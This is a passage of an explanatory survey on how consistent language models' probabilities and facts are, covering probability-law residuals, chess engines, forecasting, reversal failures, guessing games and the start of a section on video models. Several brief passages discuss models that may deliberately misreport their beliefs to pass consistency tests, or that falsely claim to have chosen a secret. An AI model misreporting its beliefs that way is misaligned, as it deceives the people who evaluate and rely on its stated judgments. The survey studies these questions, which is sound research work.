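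Potash measures such gaps in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The direct answer has log-odds of 0.62 and the answer implied by the parts has log-odds of 1.27, so the residual is about −0.65. It is negative because the direct answer is lower. On this scale, doubling a probability from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from a third to a half. For probabilities close to one half, a residual of 0.1 is a gap of about 2.5 percentage points. The residual doesn't show which answer is wrong, since the model may be right about the claim and wrong about the source.

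Recent models do well on the better-known laws. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on 50 English items and found that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke the conjunction rule, while the worst model broke it 10% of the time. The same five models got 28% to 33% of comparisons backwards in a dose-response test, where a probability should keep rising or keep falling as some quantity grows. Breaking the conjunction rule is a textbook human error, so models may have learned to follow it as a rule for that kind of question.

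A model whose probabilities obey one law of probability may still break another. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For each of three mutually exclusive labels, they asked Jev whether the label applied to a passage and, separately, whether it did not. The probabilities for a label and its negation had a sum that differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average. Yet the probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. A small excess in each label's probability has little effect on the sum for a label and its negation, but it accumulates across three labels.

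### Contradictions in chess engines and forecasts

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such tests for systems that outperform the people who would have to grade them. Their clearest case is Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human and rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights doesn't change who is winning, but it changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but gave Black no chance of winning after that move was played.

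Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced its failures by a factor of three to seven. An adversarial search over positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. A system can therefore be excellent overall and still contradict itself, so a few contradictions are limited evidence about a language model.

Fluri and colleagues also collected forecasts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of pairs of a question and its negation, and on 12.5% of sets of paraphrases. In 16% of cases, its forecasts for a quantity such as a sports record moved the wrong way over the years. Its highest rate, 58.8%, was on Bayes' rule, which requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A), since both are the chance that A and B both happen. That rate isn't comparable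 with the others, because the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap above 0.04 counts as strong, compared with 0.2 for negation.

To measure how much of this was chance, they asked the model the same question four times in identical words. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations in the paraphrase test. They also told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong violations on negation fell to 2.9%, but those on paraphrases rose to 17.3%, so the instruction did not make the model's forecasts more coherent in general.

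### Turning incoherence into a betting loss

Violations of different probability laws are hard to compare unless they are measured in a common unit, such as money. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two events, exactly one of which will happen. A bettor who accepted these as fair prices for bets that each pay 1 if the event happens would spend 1.10 on both and get back 1, whichever event happened. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists whenever a set of probabilities breaks the laws.

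Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used the largest guaranteed profit as their measure for ten different laws. Their bets take place in an artificial market whose payoffs depend on the logarithm of the price. If a model gives p to an event and q to its opposite, the profit is

−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, which should add up to 1, give a profit of about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss that total by 0.1, but they give a profit of about 0.057, because the same error is more profitable when a probability is near 0 or 1.

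By this standard, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of negation checks on questions from prediction markets. Paleka and colleagues then compared the forecasters' consistency with their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. On the market questions, the correlation between profit and Brier score was 0.92 for one law about conditional probabilities but only 0.20 for the law of total probability. On questions drawn from news articles, it was −0.11 for the law of total probability and −0.36 for negation. How well consistency predicts accuracy therefore depends heavily on the law chosen, and some of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

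Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts the answers until no one could make a guaranteed profit by betting on their inconsistencies. The system became more consistent on the probability laws built into it, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. They also point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and total probability, the last because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

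### Sampling as a source of bias

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation borrowed from the psychology of human judgment. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather and half about politics. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

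People's answers to such questions deviate from zero in a regular pattern. Sums with as many plus signs as minus signs average near zero. Sums with one extra plus sign average above zero, and sums with two extra plus signs average about twice as far above it. All four language models showed the same pattern, and the larger models deviated less. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question five times, the models' answers also varied most for events with a probability near 50%, as people's answers do.

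Their preferred explanation is a model called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that the judge has a coherent underlying probability θ for each event but can't read it off directly. Instead, the judge draws N imagined cases at that rate and combines the count with a prior expectation centred on one half. The average judgment is then

θ × N / (N + 2β) + β / (N + 2β),

where β is the strength of the prior. With eight samples and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, so an event with an underlying probability of 0.9 receives 0.82 on average. In the sum above, the parts that depend on θ cancel out, and the three terms leave 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1. Every further plus sign adds another 0.1.

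The explanation fits the pattern, but so does a rival theory in which noise corrupts the samples, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't distinguish the two. They propose that next-word training produces something like the Bayesian Sampler's calculation, assuming that a language model reports its underlying probability truthfully. They also assume that this probability is coherent, and they did not look for it inside the models.

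### Latent Coherence

Potash's *Latent Coherence*, a preprint from October 2026, tests seven recent models against the law of total probability. Scientist AI, a proposed system whose training would penalise violations of this law, prompted Potash to test whether ordinary models already obey it when they have to infer the unknown fact from evidence.

Each item gives the model a short set of records. There are four families:

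- In the source items, one to three sources report on a claim, and the model sees how often each was right before. The unknown fact is whether one source is careful or careless.
- In the diagnostic items, an inspection log describes a faulty machine, and the unknown fact is which of three faults it has.
- In the causal items, a table counts outcomes under two treatments, and the unknown fact is a background condition that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.
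- The HoVer items come from an existing set of factual claims that combine several statements. Potash had a language model replace the real names with invented ones, so that the models under test could not answer from memory. The unknown fact is whether a linking statement is true, or how reliable one source is.

Most families have a full version that states every number and a qualitative version that uses phrases such as "usually". Because Potash generated the items from known numbers, each has an exact right answer. In one source item, the chance that a textile plant will close is 0.307. The chance that a newspaper is careful is 0.258, and the chance of closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. These numbers satisfy the law of total probability, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

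The model receives each question in a separate call, without its other answers. With two possibilities, this takes five calls: one for the probability of the claim, two for the probabilities of the possibilities, and two for the probability of the claim given each possibility. Every model answered the same 1,590 prompts.

### Splitting noise from incoherence

A large residual may come from unstable answers or from a lasting conflict between them. To separate these, Potash asked some items in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The residual for item i in wording k is treated as a sum, r(i,k) = μ(i) + e(i,k), in which μ(i) is the item's lasting residual and e(i,k) is noise that averages zero. The calculation has two steps:

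noise² = the average over items of the variance of r across the three wordings

persistent² = the average over items of (mean r across the three wordings)² − noise² / 3

The subtraction is needed because an average of three noisy residuals still contains a third of the noise variance. If the result is negative, the persistent part counts as zero.

Suppose one model has residuals of 0.9, 0 and −0.9 on every item, and another has residuals of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The average absolute residual is 0.6 for both. The first model's noise is 0.9 and its persistent part is zero, so averaging over wordings would remove the conflict. Averaging would barely reduce the conflict in the second model, where the noise is 0.1 and the persistent part is about 0.6.

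The table gives Potash's results in log-odds. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Effort setting | Mean residual | Persistent part | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | 0.08 | 0.08 [0.02, 0.13] | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 0.12 | 0.00 [0.00, 0.14] | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | high | 0.15 | 0.27 [0.10, 0.40] | 0.30 | 16,900 |
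| Grok 4.7 | low | 0.21 | 0.21 [0.00, 0.32] | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium | 0.26 | 0.28 [0.10, 0.40] | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | high | 0.26 | 0.11 [0.00, 0.25] | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium | 0.37 | 0.35 [0.15, 0.48] | 0.64 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between the direct answer and the one assembled from parts. The difference between them is not statistically significant, but both are significantly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku.

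GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual and about the same noise, but GLM's residuals scatter around zero as the wording changes, while many of Gemini's scatter around a nonzero value. Averaging over rewordings should therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but leave much of Gemini's. The evidence for this difference is not strong, because the two confidence intervals overlap widely.

The persistent part can exceed the mean residual, as it does for DeepSeek, because it comes from a different set of questions and squaring gives large conflicts extra weight. DeepSeek's probabilities were almost exactly coherent on most items but far from coherent on a few.

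### Where the conflicts occur

Every model had residuals close to zero on the source and diagnostic items that stated all the numbers. Vague language alone had little effect. On the qualitative diagnostic items, Gemini's mean residual was 0.075 and Haiku's was 0.110. These rose to 0.64 and 0.80 on the qualitative HoVer items, which also require the model to combine several linked statements. For all seven models, the probabilities given to the possibilities for an unknown fact typically added up to within 0.02 of 1.

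The persistent conflicts mostly differ in size and direction from item to item, so adding a constant to the answers would not remove them. This rules out a fixed bias like the one that made a small model answer YES to every logic question. The small overall biases also differ between models, with Haiku's direct answers tending to be higher than those calculated from its component answers and Gemini's tending to be lower. A pull towards one half shared by all language models should push them in the same direction on the same items. Potash concludes that the failures probably come from each model's own training rather than a shared heuristic, which counts against the most general form of Zhu and Griffiths's account.

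Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is mechanical, because a large residual guarantees a large error in the direct answer, the assembled answer, or both. Users can still flag unreliable answers this way, but the correlation isn't independent evidence that incoherent answers come from a poor model of the world. A large residual also doesn't show which answer to trust. When the two answers differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds, the assembled one was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku.

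Longer reasoning was not linked to greater coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and DeepSeek used about forty times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol. Models from different developers differ in more than reasoning length, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. Wordings that drew out more reasoning produced probabilities that were neither more nor less coherent, with correlations between −0.08 and +0.13. Reasoning may still be useful. Filbry and colleagues found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs, but do far better with reasoning and the ability to run code. They compared models with and without these abilities, while Potash compared shorter and longer reasoning in models that all reasoned.

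The study is small and has a single author. Its main comparison covers 90 items with an inferred unknown fact, and the split between noise and incoherence depends on 83 sets of questions from 57 items. The models also ran at different effort settings. GLM and DeepSeek had no medium setting and ran at high, and Potash ran Grok at low to save money, so the ranking partly reflects these choices. The three wordings differ only in their opening words, and every conditional question told the model to suppose it had learned something "from a completely reliable check". If a model misreads that phrase, the resulting conflict appears under every wording and counts as persistent incoherence.

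### How much averaging removes

Forecasting studies also find that much of the incoherence remains after averaging. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return. They sorted possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, although they sum to 0.7833. The profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's incoherent probabilities varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked similarly on both measures.

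Averaging five answers from GPT-OSS-120B helped only a little, because 95% of its answers were identical all five times. But Andrews and Sarkar repeated the same prompt, while Potash changed the words, and a model that answers identical prompts consistently can still change its answer when the wording changes slightly. GPT-OSS-120B did react to irrelevant changes. Its incoherence rose when the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%, and rose much more when they said that their gut feeling was "around 70%". If such a remark pulls every answer towards 70%, it raises the probabilities of both an event and its opposite.

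In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster that combines GPT-5.1 with news searches. Averaging ten runs reduced consistency violations by about 42% for sets of events whose probabilities should add up to 1, and by 53% for events where one implies another. It also improved the Brier score by 6.6%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed all the violations but improved the score by only 2.8%.

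Yuan and colleagues got a larger improvement, 9.3%, from a second model that read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and reconciled them. When the second model could not see the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. The forecaster's separate runs had apparently produced useful information that was missing from their final probabilities. But each run did its own searches, so two conflicting forecasts may be based on different articles. In that case, they would not show that GPT-5.1 holds contradictory beliefs about the same evidence.

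### Missing or misreported probabilities

Potash's design separates noise from lasting conflict, but it doesn't show whether the conflict is a representation failure or an alignment failure. Suppose a model has the underlying probabilities from the careful-source example, 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.78, and, as in the Bayesian Sampler, reports each probability θ as 0.8θ + 0.1. Its direct answer will average 0.724, and its other answers will imply 0.711. The residual is about +0.06 in log-odds, however many times the tester asks. The underlying probabilities are coherent, yet the test would record persistent incoherence almost as large as GPT-6.1 Sol's. A model with no underlying probability for the claim, which made up each answer separately, could produce the same residual.

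The way a tester reads out a probability can also create incoherence. Li, He and Li asked Qwen3.8-27B a set of questions and either took the probability it gave to "yes" as its next word or had it write a probability down. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the next-word probabilities missed that total by 0.293 on average, and the written ones by 0.122. The errors also went in opposite directions. Judged by its next-word probabilities, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, while the written answers more often accepted both. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so at least part of the incoherence must come from how the probability was obtained, and neither method can be assumed to give the model's real opinion, if it has one.

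In one of Potash's causal items that DeepSeek failed, a table recorded how many batteries kept their capacity after slow or fast charging. Most of the slow-charged ones came from an older production line. The question was how likely a battery picked from the whole group would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek gave the right share of batteries from each line and the right success rate for each line, which together imply an answer of 0.605. Its direct answer was 0.6735, exactly the success rate among the batteries that had been charged slowly, so it had evidently answered a question about those batteries instead of the whole group. DeepSeek could extract all the information it needed, so a missing representation is unlikely to explain the error, though this is a single answer about a table in the prompt.

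Asking related questions together gives more ambiguous evidence. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost vanished. The model may have a coherent forecast that separate questions don't elicit. Or it may use its first few answers to calculate the rest so that the sums are correct, which requires arithmetic but no prior forecast.

A tester can also compare a model's stated probabilities with its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) bases a test on this comparison. If a stated probability reflects all the model's information about an event, the model's choices should give no further information about whether the event occurs. If they do, the stated probability leaves out information the model has. This test addresses misreporting more directly than checking sums does, but the paper acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated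 model could still pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

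## Tests of whether a language model keeps to the same facts

A tester can ask about one fact in several ways instead of checking whether a model's probabilities obey a law. For two cities, the tester might ask which is farther north, then ask for each city's latitude and for directions from one to the other. If the model takes all its answers from one stored map, the answers should be consistent with each other even where the map is wrong.

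### Repeated mistakes

In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o made the same mistakes regardless of the exact phrasing or language of the prompt. But substantially different prompts that relied on the same underlying information often gave inconsistent results. They conclude that GPT-4o's responses may not reflect a single universal world model.

A repeated mistake is better evidence of a shared source than a repeated correct answer. Two reliable but unconnected processes will often agree on the one true answer, but they have little reason to make the same mistake, because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose each question has ten possible answers, and a model can reach an answer by two routes, each right 80% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. If the routes are unconnected, they give the same correct answer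 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time. If both read from one stored fact, those figures are 80% and 20%. A shared source therefore makes a matching correct answer only 1.25 times as likely, but a matching mistake 45 times as likely.

However, the shared source may not be a map of the world. *Evidence for Systematic Bias in the Spatial Memory of Large Language Models*, on Heidelberg University's GIScience blog, describes a test of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The models made consistent errors about the direction between cities such as Portland and Toronto. Portland, Oregon, is north of Toronto, but someone reasoning from the fact that Canada is north of the United States would get this backwards. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time on questions that invite this error. The models come from three developers and do not share an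 internal map, so the errors likely come from their training text or from a rule of thumb about countries. A model using such a rule would repeat its mistake however the question was worded, but it might still give the correct latitude for each city.

This could explain both of Wolfram and Schein's findings, if a reworded question triggers the same rule and a different task triggers another. Quanta Magazine similarly describes language models as containing huge numbers of heuristics rather than the one coherent model researchers had hoped to find.

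The disagreement could also arise after the model has retrieved the right information. In *LLMs have "mental" models*, Robertson and Wolff tested language models on pulley problems and inferred from their answers that they have a latent model of the pulleys. The language models' explanations, however, missed the difference between connected and unconnected systems. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the latent model is uncoupled from explicit reasoning, which would be an alignment failure.

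### Orderings in time and space

Lin and colleagues tested dates in the same way as the positions of US cities. They took three sets of twenty dated items, called Art, Ancient and Recent, and asked 12 models about every pair in both orders, for 380 questions per set. They drew each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers are consistent, the items can be arranged in a line with every arrow pointing forwards, which is impossible if any of the arrows form a loop.

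Finding the smallest set of arrows to remove is slow, so Lin and colleagues used an approximation. They ranked the items by the number of arrows pointing at each and counted the arrows that pointed against this ranking. A better ranking may exist, so the count can overstate the inconsistency. They divided the count by 190, the largest number of arrows that could need changing. The table gives the scores as percentages.

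| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent | US cities, east–west | US cities, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| o1-mini | 21.9 | 36.8 | 14.5 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.2 | 56.1 | 50.1 | 83.9 | 17.9 |

For o4-mini, a score of 14.7% means that about 28 of its 380 answers would have to change. GPT-4o was more consistent than o4-mini on all three sets of dates, although o4-mini is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not. This may be because o4-mini is smaller and knows fewer dates. Reasoning can't supply a date that a model never learned, and a model that has to guess will sometimes create a loop.

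Lin and colleagues also drew maps from the models' answers. They reversed the backward arrows, which left a complete order of the US states from west to east and from south to north. GPT-4o's map resembled the real one, with some local errors, while the positions on Qwen2-7B's map were close to random. One would expect GPT-4o's result from a model that has a roughly correct map but occasionally gives answers that contradict it, but a lookup table of mostly correct comparisons would produce the same drawing, because the researchers' program made the answers consistent.

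In another experiment, researchers supplied the facts in the prompt, so the models did not have to remember them. GPT-4o made no errors when given the coordinates of every point on an invented map. When given only each point's position relative to the next, it got 73% of east–west comparisons wrong, compared with 27% for DeepSeek-R1 and none for o4-mini. Guessing would get only about half wrong, so GPT-4o must often have reversed the direction. The wording may have contributed, since "Object 0 to Object 1 is east" can be read in two ways. DeepSeek-R1 also made mistakes with a family tree, concluding that one person was both Z's great-grandfather and X's grandmother. The prompt contained all the facts needed to avoid this, so the model must have combined them incorrectly.

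### An answering bias that looks like a contradiction

*Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents VisFactor, a benchmark that adapts a 1976 set of psychological tests for language models that accept images. In three of the tests, the model judges whether two figures match. These tests use remembered shapes, remembered maps, and drawings that may show the same cube. Each item has four variants. One states that A matches B, another states that A differs from B, and the other two repeat these statements with A and B swapped. The contradiction rate is the share of statement-and-negation pairs to which a model gives the same answer, whether yes or no. A consistent model scores 0%, and a model that guesses scores about 50%.

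| Model | Shapes | Maps | Cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.4% | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.3% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 9.1% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 89.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers report figures under 10% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is true of the models' averages but not of Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on cubes.

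Qwen-2.5-VL-72B had a contradiction rate of 100% because it gave the same label every time, whatever the image showed. We therefore can't infer from its answers what it saw, or conclude from the contradiction rate that it had a confused picture of the figures. VisFactor gives credit for an item only if all four answers are right, so this bias reduced the model's accuracy on these tests to zero. The researchers use the bias to explain why the model did worse on the whole benchmark than a version less than half its size.

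The same kind of bias probably explains most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's result, an average self-contradiction rate of 87%. A model that ignored the images and used both labels equally would contradict itself half the time, so a rate of 87% requires a strong preference for one label. A model that gave one label 93% of the time, whatever the question, would reach that rate, since 0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 0.87. The researchers instead present the result as evidence that strong models can still be incoherent. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have processed many of the figures correctly despite its answers. Villuri and colleagues found accurate information about validity inside a small model that answered YES to every logic question.

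A low contradiction rate can also hide errors. GPT-5.5 got all four variants right for only 24 of the 42 cube items, but it contradicted itself on just 4 of 84 pairs, so at least 14 of the 18 items it failed had no contradiction of this kind. On each of those 14 or more items, it either kept to the same wrong verdict throughout or changed its verdict when the cubes swapped places, which is also a contradiction but isn't included in the rate.

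### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also state a fact correctly in one direction but not in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents and asked for the famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, couldn't name her son.

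Far more text mentions Tom Cruise than his mother, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts that put a description before a name, in the form "The composer of this piece is this person". The model gave the right name about 97% of the time when a question followed the same order, but it almost never gave the right description when the question started from the name. In these reversed tests, the model gave the correct answer no higher probability than a random one from the same set. Shifting a threshold would therefore not have recovered the answer, although it did for the model that always answered YES.

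Language models can usually reverse a statement that appears in their prompt, so the gap comes from what they store during training, not from a lack of logic. Next-word prediction rewards a model for producing the mother's name after the son's, but it rewards the opposite order only if the training text contains it. This is closer to a representation failure than to an alignment failure, because a model with a single record of the family could use it to name either person. The gap isn't always a contradiction, since a model can answer "I don't know" without denying that the son exists. A reasoning model might be able to get around the gap by listing famous people and recalling each one's mother until one fits.

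Lin and colleagues suggest that full self-consistency may be inherently difficult for current designs, because next-word prediction creates forward relations without the backward links that consistency requires. Their own results limit this argument, since GPT-4o compared twenty US cities in both orders without contradicting itself.

### Explaining a concept and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), reports a finding similar to Wolfram and Schein's about different tasks. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94% of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the researchers scored its failures to use them on a scale from 0 (no failures) to 1 (no better than chance). The average score was 0.55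 for classifying examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing them. On a yes-or-no classification, 0.55 means that a little over a quarter of the answers were wrong.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme. The model probably didn't lack the concept of rhyme, because it could state the rule and detect the error. It may have lost track of the rule while choosing the word. The failures in classification are harder to explain this way, because they involve judging a finished example. A model may have learned the definition as text, separately from whatever it uses to judge examples.

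The researchers also ran a test that needs no answer key. They had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the result was an example. On the same scale from 0 to 1, disagreement ranged from almost 0 for some reasoning models to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

*Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed two tests of whether a model's answers to different prompts agree. In the test of compositional consistency, replacing a step in a question with the model's own answer to that step should not change the final answer. If a model names *Everything Everywhere All at Once* as the best film of 2022, it should give the same running time for "the best film of 2022" as for that film. The test of hypothetical consistency checks whether a model can predict how it would respond to another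 prompt. Several GPT-3 and GPT-4 models did poorly on both.

To test hypothetical consistency, Chen and colleagues gave a model the beginning of a text and five possible continuations, and asked it to pick the one it had written itself. The smaller GPT-3 models did no better than chance (20%). The largest, davinci-003, picked its own continuation 26% to 31% of the time for Wikipedia articles and 30% to 37% for everyday dialogues. GPT-4 did better in a separate comparison. Poor results on this test are weak evidence about a world model, because the test is about the model itself. A model could represent many facts about films accurately and still fail to predict its own output, unless its training included predicting its own behaviour.

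### Guessing games without a secret

A guessing game tests whether a model keeps to a fact it claims to have chosen. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) discusses twenty questions, in which the model says it has thought of an object, answers the player's questions, and finally reveals the object. If the player regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model never committed to an object. They describe it as playing the part of someone who has chosen one, while many objects remain possible and the range narrows as the game proceeds.

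*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the model's supposed choice changes. The researchers gave a model ten numbers, or ten named things with lists of attributes, and told it to choose one in secret. Another model asked the questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so this question never became part of the game. They also had a language model check whether the answers in the game contradicted each other.

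| Model answering the questions | Numbers: turns on which the choice changed | Numbers: games with contradictory answers | Things: turns on which the choice changed | Things: games with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 29% | 27% | 7% |
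| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 0% | 33% | 2% |

In most settings, the choice changed at least once in every game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning, named a different number after every turn, yet its answers in the game never contradicted each other. The models without reasoning ran at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain their changes. The researchers report that the models kept to a choice when the conversation explicitly stated it.

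Reasoning had mixed effects on the choice. In the number game, it made Seed-1.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 change more often and Claude less often. With named things, it made DeepSeek change less often and Claude almost three times as often. Luo and colleagues suggest that reasoning models overthink simple games, but they did not test this. They couldn't run some reasoning variants, including Claude's, at temperature 0, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

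Reasoning had a clearer effect on contradictions. It cut the share of DeepSeek's games with contradictions from 81% to 29% with numbers and from 41% to 7% with things, and it eliminated contradictions in Seed's number games. The models may have used their reasoning to check against earlier answers, which would keep the answers compatible without requiring a fixed choice.

### Whether a missing choice is a missing world state

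A town's latitude is fixed before anyone asks a model about it, but a secret number exists only if the model picks one. Next-word training does little to encourage this. When a character in a written dialogue thinks of a secret number, a reader can't know which number it is. The best prediction of the rest of the dialogue therefore spreads probability over every number that fits the answers so far, and committing to one would make the prediction worse.

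To answer consistently, a model only needs to track the candidates that its answers have not ruled out. A model that does this has a coherent picture of the game, even though it falsely claims to have chosen one candidate. Failure to commit to a choice is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a coherent world model. Contradictory answers are better evidence, because a model that gives them has lost track even of the remaining candidates. However, the checking model was instructed to treat ambiguous or missing logical steps as potential inconsistencies, so it may have counted too many contradictions.

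A transformer could make a real choice without writing it down. At each turn it can draw on the activations from the opening of the conversation, which do not change, so a choice encoded there would remain available. Luo and colleagues asked the model for its "belief" and did not examine its activations, so a model could have held a stable choice and misreported it. But the answers in the game show no sign of a stable choice. If a model answered each question truthfully about its current favourite, no answer would rule that favourite out. GPT-4o named a new number on 43% of turns, so either its answers didn't come from its favourite or the favourite changed for reasons outside the game.

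In a small training experiment, Luo and colleagues also found that making a model's choice more stable did not make its answers consistent. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B on 1,009 games without contradictory answers. One version learned to keep the probabilities of its declared choice close to their starting values. Its choice changed on 14% of turns, down from 37%, but every game still contained contradictory answers. They trained another version only on the replies that named the choice. Its choice still changed on 32% of turns, but only 14% of its games contained contradictions.

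Earlier experiments on number sequences suggest that consistent answers don't require a commitment either. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models short sequences that fit several rules. For example, 7, 11, 15 can continue with 19 under one rule and with 15 under another on the list they gave the models. In separate conversations, they asked a model for the next number and for the rule. The two answers matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. They would have expected 9% to 15% if the models had picked at random among the valid options.

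This agreement has some of the value as evidence that a repeated mistake has, because more than one answer is correct and the truth can't explain why the model keeps giving the same one. But a general preference for certain kinds of rule could produce the same agreement without any stored decision. Instructions to choose randomly among the valid rules made little difference. Bartsch and colleagues also examined the probabilities text-davinci-003 assigned to possible answers, and found that it almost always ranked the other correct continuations above every incorrect number. The consistency tests always took the top-ranked answer, so the model could keep giving one continuation while still assigning probability to the others.

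## Tests that return a video model to a place it has shown

Researchers test whether a video model is self-consistent by steering the camera away from a place it has shown and then back again. If a video opens on a kitchen with a door to the left of the window, every later view of that wall should show the same arrangement, unless the kitchen has been altered in the meantime. The first view therefore gives researchers a layout to compare with later ones. In a guessing game, by contrast, a language model's replies can refer to a secret number that was never chosen.

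### Smooth video of an impossible room

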